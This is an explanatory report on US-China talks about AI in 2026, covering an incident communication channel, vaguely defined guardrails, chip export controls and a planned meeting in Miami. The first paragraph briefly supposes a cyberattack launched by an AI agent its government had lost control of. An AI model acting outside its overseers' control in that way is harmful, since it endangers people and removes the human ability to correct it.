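In September the White House said that the next exchange between the United States and China would take place by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). An incident channel could help in a crisis, for example by letting one government explain that a cyberattack came from an AI agent it had lost control of, but neither government would learn from it what the other is building. Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

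The chip rental rule had strained relations by the time of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19. As of November 18, officials were expected to hold the first session on safety but had not yet done so. Bessent nonetheless presented the understanding on military decisions as a major achievement. The next day Trump announced the guardrails and said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." His remark suggests that at least one leader no longer regards superintelligence as science fiction. But WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody gave details of what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply.

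The two governments have not decided whether to discuss chips in the same talks. Brookings lists export controls and China's access to American models among the questions they need to address. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that separate meetings on chips might create a better atmosphere. Keeping chips out makes it easier to agree on incident reports and human control of weapons. But a limit on what developers may build would require both countries to give up far more, so negotiators would probably need something large to trade. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he is right, Beijing would be accepting limits that kept it in second place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again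 in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and the rare earth controls expire.
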